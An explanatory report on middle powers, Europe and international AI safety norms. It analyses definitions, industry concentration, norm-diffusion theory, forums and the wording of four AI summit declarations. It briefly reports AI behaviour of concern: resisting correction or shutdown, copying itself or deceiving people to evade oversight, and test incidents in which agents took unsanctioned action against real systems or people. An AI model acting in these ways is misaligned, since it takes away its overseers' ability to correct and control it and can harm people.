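# Middle powers and Europe in setting international AI safety norms

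## What is a middle power in AI, and what is a safety norm?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, work through long research tasks and operate a computer on a user's behalf. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies several risks that narrower systems do not carry: substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Governments in Nairobi and Berlin face these risks too, although the companies that train the models answer to other governments.

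Since 2023, governments have tried to agree on how developers should test AI models, when they should withhold one from release, and whom they should tell when something goes wrong. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit that year, and South Korea, France and India hosted later ones. Diplomats tend to describe such hosts as middle powers, and the shared expectations they hope to establish as norms. Neither term has a precise definition, and some of the disagreement about what these states can achieve is about what the terms cover.

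### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of a middle power. According to Schwab and colleagues, they usually classify states by some mix of material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how governments describe themselves. The classification changes with the criterion used. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom do well on material strength. Judging states by whether they habitually build coalitions and work through international bodies can include a small rich country such as Norway and exclude a larger one that prefers to act alone.

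Whether a country calls itself a middle power depends on its ambitions, which makes India hard to classify. The October 2026 Hindustan Times column *How to survive a predatory world order* counts India and Brazil as middle powers but notes that some people in both countries expect them to become great powers. It treats perhaps ten or fifteen G20 members as easy cases, including Canada, Indonesia, South Africa and South Korea. Russia is harder to place because it has a large nuclear arsenal but a weak economy. So are the Netherlands and Taiwan, which are small but home to firms that the chip industry cannot replace, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose interests extend far beyond its region. The column treats the European Union as the most integrated coalition of middle powers. The group has no agreed leader. When Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged such countries at Davos in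 January 2026 to act together, Brazil, South Africa and India were unsure that Canada had the authority to lead them.

Writers on AI governance use the term more narrowly. The policy analyst Anton Leicht applies it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues start from that usage but think wealth is the wrong test, because it leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons. In their sample, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on model providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Schwab and colleagues therefore define an AI middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or law-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy a model and what they must demonstrate about it. Such a state cannot regulate the creation of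 the model and has to govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

Whether a country is a middle power then depends on what counts as a frontier developer. The EU AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, so a model can be general-purpose and still be years behind. Schwab and colleagues define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold they take from Senate Bill 53, a 2025 Californian law. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models. Outside estimates put both companies below the threshold as of 30 July 2026, so both countries count as middle powers.

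A different threshold might change where they fall. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Training computation is also only a proxy for ability, so a developer that learned to train more efficiently could build a frontier model and still stay below the threshold.

The twenty jurisdictions in the study are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The researchers chose this sample to spread across nine regional groupings, and partly by which languages they could read. No Nordic country has its own entry (though EU instruments reach Denmark, Finland and Sweden), and Indonesia, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia are also missing.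 The researchers scored each jurisdiction on economic weight, defence, resources and computing infrastructure, diplomatic agility, democratic and AI-governance institutions, and participation in international AI governance. The scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, and no gap between consecutive scores is wider than 0.55. The researchers offer this as evidence that the sample spans a wide range. Within the sample, at least, there is also no natural break that could mark where the middle powers stop.

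Here, a middle power is any state or bloc other than the United States and China with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic reach to influence international rules. This definition is looser than the one based on frontier developers, and it includes the Nordic countries. Middle-income countries are those in the World Bank's middle-income bands, such as India, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, and several of these are also middle powers.

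### How concentrated the industry is

In 2025, private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies worldwide. About 83% of it, $285.9 billion, went to the United States, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. China came second with $12.4 billion, but that figure understates Chinese investment because it leaves out state money. By one estimate, Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The United Kingdom received $5.9 billion, France $4.4 billion, Canada $4.3 billion, India $4.1 billion, Germany $3.9 billion, South Korea $1.8 billion and Japan $1.1 billion. Together, these seven countries received about $25 billion, less than a tenth of the American total.

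Besides money, another measure is computing capacity, or "compute", since training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where those chips go. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. The American share is still growing, and reached 78% of newly acquired capacity in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), who drew on the same research in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found in an earlier count that by May 2025 they played only marginal roles in the large chip clusters that AI depends on.

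A country can host AI compute that foreign companies own. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Some of that hardware is outside the United States, so a data centre near Frankfurt can count towards Germany's share of compute by location and an American company's share by ownership.

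The models follow the same pattern. Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of "notable" models, chosen for technical advance, historical significance or heavy citation. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

The middle powers have quite different kinds of AI industries. South Korea comes closest to being a third producer of models, after the United States and China. LG's research arm made four of the models on the 2025 list, and the Korean science ministry, citing Epoch AI's list, now credits the country with eight for that year. The difference is probably due to Epoch AI continuing to add older models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) rates Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones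 but stresses how much the country achieved with far fewer resources. Korean firms also lead in the memory chips that AI processors need.

France has Mistral, which now also sells computing capacity and hosts other companies' models, and relies increasingly on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money. Canada has Cohere. The United Kingdom attracts more private AI investment than any country except the United States and China. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet. Japan's main new venture, Noetra, has 44 investors and aims to build models for robots and factories. It plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so American export law can still apply to it. The UAE's influence comes from its capital. It was not among the top fifteen destinations for private AI investment in 2025, but the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX is a partner in Stargate,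 an American data-centre project that may cost as much as $500 billion.

For now, Germany and India matter mainly as markets and as sites for foreign companies' infrastructure. Google has said it will spend $6.4 billion on cloud facilities in Germany between 2026 and 2029. Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for India, more than four times what private investors put into Indian AI companies in 2025.

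Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, argue that a government's options depend partly on whether an activity belongs to a firm headquartered in the country or merely takes place on its territory. In their map of the AI supply chain, Swiss companies occupy nine positions, while operations on Swiss territory account for one. Vietnamese companies occupy one position, and operations on Vietnamese territory account for four. They add that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself.

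In June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Users in other countries lost access through a decision in which their governments had no part.

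### What a norm is and how one spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the usual starting point in political science, defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" distinguishes a norm from behaviour that is merely regular. A norm exists when people disapprove of those who break it.

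An AI safety practice becomes a norm when governments and companies come to expect it of one another, whether or not any law requires it. One candidate is pre-deployment testing, in which a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Another is the capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers an agreed action, such as extra safeguards or a halt. A third is incident reporting, which means telling authorities or other states about a serious failure or misuse. Verification would let outsiders check whether governments and companies had done what they promised.

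Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications it prompts. Their example is the United States, which felt it had to explain why it went on using land mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to explain this without a norm against land mines. Finnemore and Sikkink treat the existence of a norm as separate from any change in behaviour, because the effect on behaviour is what researchers want to find out. Similarly, an AI company that explains at length why it skipped a safety test provides evidence that a norm exists, but also that the norm did not prevent the company from skipping the test.

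On their account a successful norm passes through three stages.

1. **Emergence.** People with strong views about proper conduct, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, propose the norm and try to persuade governments. The Swiss businessman Henry Dunant did this for the protection of wounded soldiers after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. Entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they always compete with norms that people already hold.
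2. **Cascade.** Once enough states have adopted the norm, others follow, increasingly by imitation. They want to conform and to look legitimate, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Pressure from their own citizens matters less than before.
3. **Internalisation.** The norm turns into habit. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote.

Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines spread faster. About sixty states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year. In both cases, adoption sped up when roughly a third of the world's states supported the norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that cascades rarely begin earlier.

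They call that fraction tentative, and they concede that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens and cannot predict when it will. Many norms never reach a tipping point. A third of the UN's membership today is about 64 states, and a well-attended summit could collect that many signatures in a day. But the states in the suffrage count had changed who could vote, which is a much bigger step than signing a statement.

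Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to banning land mines because they made them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. By this test, the United States and China are critical to any norm about how developers train or test frontier models, and most middle powers are not. This is probably the most serious theoretical difficulty for middle powers and Europe in setting AI safety norms.

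Opposition from a great power may not stop a norm from spreading. The United States refused to join the land-mine treaty, and the norm spread anyway. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that a norm can even take off because great powers oppose it, when campaigners and leading states push actively for the change. She studied the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, both of which the United States, Russia and China opposed.

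The comparison with the land-mine ban carries over only partly to AI. A state that joined the ban gave up a weapon it owned or might have bought, so every new member reduced the problem a little. A state with no frontier developer has no frontier training to give up, so its adherence to a norm on training changes less, unless it makes compliance a condition of selling in its market. The parallel works better for norms about the use of AI, for instance by police forces or hospitals, because nearly every state uses AI and has some conduct of its own to change.

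### Statements, standards, laws and treaties

A norm can take several written forms, which differ in whom they bind and what happens after a breach. Voluntary statements, such as the declarations from the AI summits, bind nobody. Governments or companies that endorse one and later ignore it face criticism and perhaps a harder time at the next negotiation. A technical standard sets out a method, such as how to document a risk assessment. Firms adopt it by choice unless a law or contract requires it, and a firm that departs from it may lose a certificate or a customer.

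A national law binds everyone within a state's jurisdiction, including foreign companies that sell there, and regulators or courts can impose fines or take a product off the market. The EU AI Act works this way across 27 countries. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and affects companies only through the laws those states pass to implement it. If a state breaks a treaty, the others can protest, retaliate or use any dispute procedure the treaty provides, but they can seldom force that state to comply.

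Most of what middle powers have written about advanced AI sits at the weak end. Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have something in at least three of these areas. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, though, and outside the EU no jurisdiction places a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model. (The count leaves out defence and national security, where governments often do not publish their rules.)

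The vocabulary of AI safety seems to have spread much further than the obligations. This doesn't necessarily mean the norm is failing. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that women's suffrage began to cascade before international organisations had written it into their rules. But the states that adopted suffrage changed their own laws, and most of these jurisdictions have not yet changed theirs on testing frontier models.

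### Where governments negotiate

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, follows a classic definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their relations according to general principles of conduct. Companies and campaign groups now attend many of the meetings on AI, but he argues that states still set the agenda and decide what to commit to and how to carry it out. Only a few states take part continuously in the most important forums.

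One of those forums is the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An AI safety institute is a state-backed organisation that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its tests. Such institutes mostly observe, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds.

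| Forum | Members | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | No fixed membership; the host invites | No vote; each government chooses whether to endorse the text |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the EU also takes part | Consensus |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Consensus |
| OECD | Mostly high-income states | Mutual agreement; a member may abstain without blocking the rest |
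| United Nations (General Assembly) | 193 states | One vote each; simple majority, or two thirds on important questions; many resolutions pass without a vote |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others may join some treaties | Ministers can adopt a treaty text by a two-thirds majority; it binds only states that ratify |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founders: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States | Agreement among members; no power to bind them |

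Each body's membership matters in practice. The United States can block a consensus in the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Among the bodies with fixed members, China belongs only to the G20 and the United Nations. African and Asian states are often absent as well. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI convention. Five were Latin American, most of the others were high-income OECD members, and none were from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia.

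## How do countries with different AI industries agree on one text?

The statement that closes an AI summit is not binding, yet governments spend weeks on its wording. The host writes a draft and sends it to other governments for comment. Some governments set red lines, which specify wording that they will not accept or cannot do without. The host revises the draft until it chooses to stop. Each government then decides whether to endorse the text, and the host publishes it with a list of the governments that did.

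A summit host can publish a statement even if some participants do not accept the wording, whereas the chair of a G20 meeting needs every participant to agree. When the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris in February 2025, France published its statement anyway, with the support of about sixty other governments.

### From the host's draft to the list of names

The European Union documents these talks unusually well because the European Commission needs the member states' approval before it endorses a statement on the Union's behalf. *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (Council of the EU, 2025) gives the timetable for the Paris summit. The Commission announced in November 2024 that it planned to endorse the summit's statements, and the member states authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. It showed drafts to national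 delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. It submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. The Council then extended its approval procedure twice, according to *End of Written Procedure* (Council of the EU, 2025), and every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. After that, the Commission would have had to consult the 27 governments again about any large change.

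At least one sentence of the summit statement changed between the draft and the final version. In the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the version that the AI Action Summit (2025) released under the same title four days later, they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums. Neither document shows who objected to the mapping. EU members had already voted for the earlier wording, so the objection probably came from someone else.

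Leaders at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 could decide whether to sign the declaration, but its wording was almost entirely settled before they arrived. The Commission told member states in mid-January that it intended to join the talks, according to the Austrian parliament's record of *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (Council of the EU, 2026). A revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the EU, 2026), reached national delegations on 10 February. It left the number of countries blank and listed the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". Three days later the same text reappeared as *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (Council of the EU, 2026). The final declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), differs from the 10 February draft in little more than corrected grammar.

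India spent the last days gathering endorsements. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, postponed the release by a day and told reporters, "We are just trying to maximise the number." He had more than 70 endorsers by then and hoped to pass 80, according to The Straits Times' *AI summit statement delayed a day to 'maximise' signatories*. When the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations. A copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade (2026) lists 89, and the foreign ministry's list has grown to 92 with the addition of Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Two of the 92 are international organisations, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. For the latecomers, the declaration worked like an open call, a statement that governments may endorse but not amend.

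Counts for Paris are just as uncertain. The AI Action Summit's first list names Estonia twice and, after the governments, includes Sciences Po, a French university, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the final total at 61 countries and regional blocs.

### Four states and three clauses

An invented example can show what a host gains and loses by insisting that every state sign. Suppose four states are drafting a statement with three clauses: one on warning other states about a model's dangerous abilities, one on outside testing before release, and one on sharing computing power with poorer countries. The host can word each clause at one of four strengths: 0 leaves the clause out, 1 takes note of the idea, 2 encourages it, and 3 commits the signatories to it.

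Companies in Alder build eight of the world's ten frontier models, and companies in Birch build the other two. Cedar, a large market, and Elm, a poorer country, have no frontier developers. The upper part of the table gives the strongest wording each state will accept.

| | Warning others | Testing before release | Sharing computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Birch | 3 | 2 | 2 |
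| Cedar | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Elm | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *Text for all four* | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Text without Alder* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *Text without Alder and Birch* | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If every state has to sign, each clause ends up at the strongest wording that the least willing state will accept, which is the lowest number in the column. Dropping Alder raises every clause by one step. Dropping Birch as well produces a firm commitment to test frontier models, but neither of the two remaining states has any frontier models to test.

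Whether the smaller group does better depends on how much weak wording is worth. Say that developers submit one model in ten to outside testers when their government has taken note of the idea, and one in two when it has encouraged it. The four-state text then gets one model tested out of Alder's and Birch's ten. The text without Alder also gets one tested, out of Birch's two. If taking note were enough to get one model in five tested, the host should keep Alder in. If it achieved nothing, the host should let Alder go. So people who agree entirely about the dangers of AI can still disagree about whom to invite. (Cedar could upset the sum by refusing to import untested models, which is a matter of leverage and not of drafting.)

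So far each state has only a ceiling, but states also have minimum demands. Suppose Elm won't sign unless the text at least encourages sharing computing power, while Alder will go no further than taking note of it. No text can satisfy both. The host might then offer to drop the testing clause if Alder accepts strength 2 on computing power. All four states sign. The finished statement shows broad agreement and doesn't mention testing, even though three of the states wanted a stronger clause on it and none argued that it was unimportant.

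### What the four summits agreed on severe risk

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. It places the main responsibility for testing on developers. The governments' agenda was to study the risks together and build "respective risk-based policies", which lets each government write its own.

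Ministers went further six months later, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They warned that a model might cause severe harm by giving real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They saw a role for themselves in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

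| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | About 60 governments and the EU | 88 countries and organisations at release |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | None; the one risk named is to "information integrity" | None; "potential security aspects" |
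| Testing | Mainly the developers' responsibility | Governments to promote outside evaluations | No duty; "audit" appears in a list of projects | A voluntary store of tools and benchmarks |
| Thresholds | None | Governments plan to identify them | None | None |
| Text | UK government | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | India's Ministry of External Affairs |

The Paris statement covers energy, jobs, digital divides and a platform for public-interest AI. It has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories "commend the role" of Bletchley and Seoul and promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to information integrity. The word "risks" occurs once, and the statement has no passages like Seoul's on weapons, human oversight or thresholds.

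The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, as CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, points out. One sentence seems to be an altered version of a sentence in the Bletchley declaration. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of the actions to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" "remains important". The later sentence replaces risks with security aspects and drops both the urgency and the mention of actions. The resemblance is close, but nothing shows that the drafters in New Delhi worked from the Bletchley text.

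### How drafters make room for disagreement

The Seoul text is the strongest of the four, but even its wording is cautious. Ministers "recognize" a role, "plan to collaborate" and have an "ambition of developing proposals". A government could do very little and still claim to have met these commitments. All four texts rely on wording like this, most of which comes from a few drafting devices.

The Bletchley Declaration uses the phrase "national circumstances" twice, once about how countries classify risks and once about why their policies may differ. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Governments resolved, for example, to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Each government decides for itself what is appropriate, so the United States and China could both accept the sentence without agreeing on any action. In the invented example, a host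 gets Alder to sign at strength 3 by writing "commit to testing where appropriate" and letting Alder decide when testing is appropriate.

A clause can suit countries with very different AI industries if its duties fall only on those with developers. Ministers in Seoul spoke of promoting outside evaluations for models "developed in our jurisdictions", which covered most of the world's frontier models for the United States and none for Rwanda. Countries with no developers were promising nothing about their own industry, and they had a reason to want the clause because it applied to the states whose models they would be using.

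In diplomatic usage, a government that "takes note" of a document acknowledges that it exists without approving of it. The phrase occurs six times in the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, mostly before initiatives that India had promoted, such as a charter on access to AI resources. It is easily mistaken for agreement. The Indian Express' *India AI Impact Summit* reported that the signatories had agreed to the charter and would promote access to AI under it, when they had only taken note of it.

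**"Voluntary and non-binding".** The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". The Bletchley Declaration doesn't use the word and was no more binding, so the repetition has no legal effect. It is probably meant to reassure. A government that opposes international rules can point to almost any paragraph to show critics at home that it has accepted none.

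The texts don't define "catastrophic" or "severe", or set a threshold for deaths or damage. Which models count as "frontier" changes over time, because governments at Bletchley used the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Defining any of these words would have given the negotiators more to disagree about, but it would also have given others a way to tell whether a government had kept its word.

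A footnote limits the scope of the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". States with military AI programmes could therefore sign it without saying anything about those programmes.

Hosts often divide the material into separate documents for different audiences. On the second day at Bletchley, the UK government issued *Safety Testing* (2023) for ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies that included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. China, India, Brazil and Kenya were not part of it. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text in Seoul, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Ministers from a larger group signed a more detailed statement a day later, and companies made their own safety commitments, which the leaders only agreed to "note". A further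 document, an annex that appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers cooperation in safety science.

When a summit splits its programme into separate texts for different signatories, a government can agree to some and not others. The United Kingdom refused to sign the main statement in Paris but signed others there on sustainability and cybersecurity, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Separate texts can also confuse the public about who has promised what. A minister can truthfully say that a summit produced commitments on testing even if only companies, or only ten governments, made them.

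### Why two governments refused in Paris

The United States declined to explain why it did not sign the statement, the Law Gazette reported. In his speech at the summit, Vice-President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he warned other governments against an "overly precautionary" approach to regulation. That general attitude explains a dislike of the subject better than it explains the refusal to sign this statement, which contained little about safety.

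More specific explanations all come second-hand. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* cites an unnamed official from a signatory country, who was at the talks and said that wording about multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS, also citing reports, gives references to inclusivity and diversity as a further reason. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh relays a *Times* account that Washington had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, AI's effect on the environment or the United Nations.

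If the *Times* was right, France met one of the three demands, since the published statement does not mention existential risk but mentions the environment and the United Nations several times. Even that may not have been a concession, because the draft of 7 February did not mention existential risk either. Timing probably also made agreement harder. The Trump administration took office on 20 January, when European delegations were already commenting on drafts, and had three weeks to change a text that dozens of governments were close to accepting. The statement ended up with the weak safety wording that might have kept Alder in the agreement in the invented example, but the United States still did not sign.

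Britain gave its reasons through a government spokesperson, who told the BBC that it agreed with much of the declaration but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to pinpoint what the government actually disagreed with. According to Unique Tokens, a person close to the government suggested to reporters that the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of the official complaint. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests, more charitably, that Britain might have been defending what it began at Bletchley. The official explanation does at least fit the text, which contains nothing about AI and national security.

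Taken at face value, the two refusals did not rule out a text that both governments could sign, with less about the United Nations and diversity and more about security. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly favours dedicated talks on the security risks of the most advanced models, which he thinks would threaten Washington less than broad rules on AI in society. He thinks safety advocates should not try to fit their concerns into a general AI summit. But if the text had focused more on security, France might have lost signatories who had come for the other subjects. Ó hÉigeartaigh also reports that several more of the Bletchley countries refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are missing from the first published list, though a missing name doesn't prove a refusal.

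### Why Washington signed in New Delhi

A year later the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he complained that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenched incumbents and shut out developing countries. He advised governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The next day the United States was listed as an endorser of the New Delhi declaration. Kratsios did not mention the declaration in his speech or give a reason for signing it.

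Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers from the declaration's wording why the United States endorsed it. The declaration makes soft commitments and repeatedly describes its frameworks as voluntary, so the endorsement may show some openness to cooperation that creates no rules or new institutions. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, was more critical. She told AFP (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) that American support showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved". The trade publication MeriTalk described the signature as part of a global shift towards "voluntary safety measures", but the declaration never mentions safety.

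The texts partly support Brookings. The New Delhi declaration omits nearly everything that reportedly bothered Washington in Paris. It does not mention existential risk, the United Nations, multilateralism, diversity or gender equality, and it never uses the word "inclusive". It does mention AI's demand for energy and natural resources, but as a reason to build efficient systems. In the preamble, governments promise to respect "national sovereignty", and much of the rest is about spreading AI more widely, which was also Kratsios's theme.

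Still, acceptable wording does not by itself explain why Washington signed. The American delegation had come to sell American technology. Kratsios used much of his speech to promote a programme for exporting American chips, cloud services and models, with new finance for developing countries. On 20 February, the United States and India also issued a separate declaration pledging an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Refusing the host's main statement the following day would have been awkward, and signing it did the United States no harm. Both explanations may well be true, but no public statement confirms either.

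### Did wider endorsement weaken the safety content?

The text with the most endorsers contains the least about safety, and the one with the fewest contains the most. CEPA thinks India deliberately sought broad support in New Delhi, and got it by using playbooks and guiding principles that create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. On this view, the summits have worked like the example of the four invented states, with the wording weakening to what the most reluctant government would accept as more governments had to agree.

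The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which addressed the risks of frontier AI and warned of catastrophic harm. Of the 28 countries on the Bletchley list, 26 also endorsed the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk" (the exceptions are Nigeria and Türkiye). The newcomers might have objected to stronger language, but the original group had already accepted it.

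China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, and the wording became stronger, which seems to fit the theory better. But nothing in the statement suggests that China stayed out because of the passages on severe risk, and China had already accepted concern about both misuse and control at Bletchley. Brazil and Ireland were also at Bletchley and are missing from the Seoul statement, but nobody takes their absence as a sign that they opposed thresholds. Ministers in Seoul could also draw on an interim scientific report on advanced AI that did not exist in November 2023.

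The theory fails more plainly in Paris. After the United States dropped out, the remaining governments could have restored whatever it had blocked, but they published a statement with no language on severe risks. The simplest explanation is that the host wanted a different kind of summit. Well before anyone refused to sign, France had planned a summit on five topics, only one of which was trust in AI. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks took place off site, in hotels around the city.

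The minimum rule explains how strong a clause can be once someone proposes it. It does not cover clauses that no one proposes, and the host decides most of what goes into the first draft. Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, the hosts and the American administration changed, and the number of endorsers roughly tripled. Four summits are too few to separate these influences properly, but the Paris case suggests that the host's agenda mattered more than the number of endorsers.

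The search for broad support may still have shaped the New Delhi text before the final push for signatures began. Vaishnaw took an extra day to collect names, but the wording had already been fixed for more than a week. If India wanted as many endorsers as possible from the outset, its drafters had a strong reason to leave out contentious clauses before anybody objected. Outsiders would then find no red lines, because no country would have had to state any.

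India's defenders reply that including more countries was itself a goal. Twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi text, up from three for the Bletchley text. Many of the new endorsers have no frontier AI developer and are unlikely to have one soon, so access to AI matters at least as much to them as the conduct of a few American and Chinese companies. According to Brookings, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, described opening the summit to the public as a deliberate effort to democratise it. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing start-up, welcomed the summit's motto about the welfare and happiness of all and said no credible Western summit would have chosen it.

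This is a fair answer to anyone who judges the New Delhi text only by how often it uses the word "risk", since the declaration is about sharing benefits rather than catastrophic harm. But endorsement is a limited form of inclusion, because a country that added its name after the wording was fixed had no part in choosing it. China endorsed the declaration although, by Perrigo's account, it was all but absent from the summit. South Africa and Nigeria, two of Africa's largest economies, signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list.

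An inclusive text can also address the dangers of AI. In Seoul, ministers from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and Mexico signed a statement that covers inclusivity, biological weapons and human oversight. A host that fears losing signatures can also put safety in a second document, as Britain did with testing at Bletchley. The New Delhi summit produced a separate set of voluntary commitments on frontier AI, but according to Perrigo these were about sharing data on how people use AI and improving AI's performance in under-represented languages. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) blames the breadth of the event. The group found it hard to build a coalition around a few concrete measures, such as limits on dangerous abilities or a standard way to report incidents, because the programme covered nearly every AI topic.

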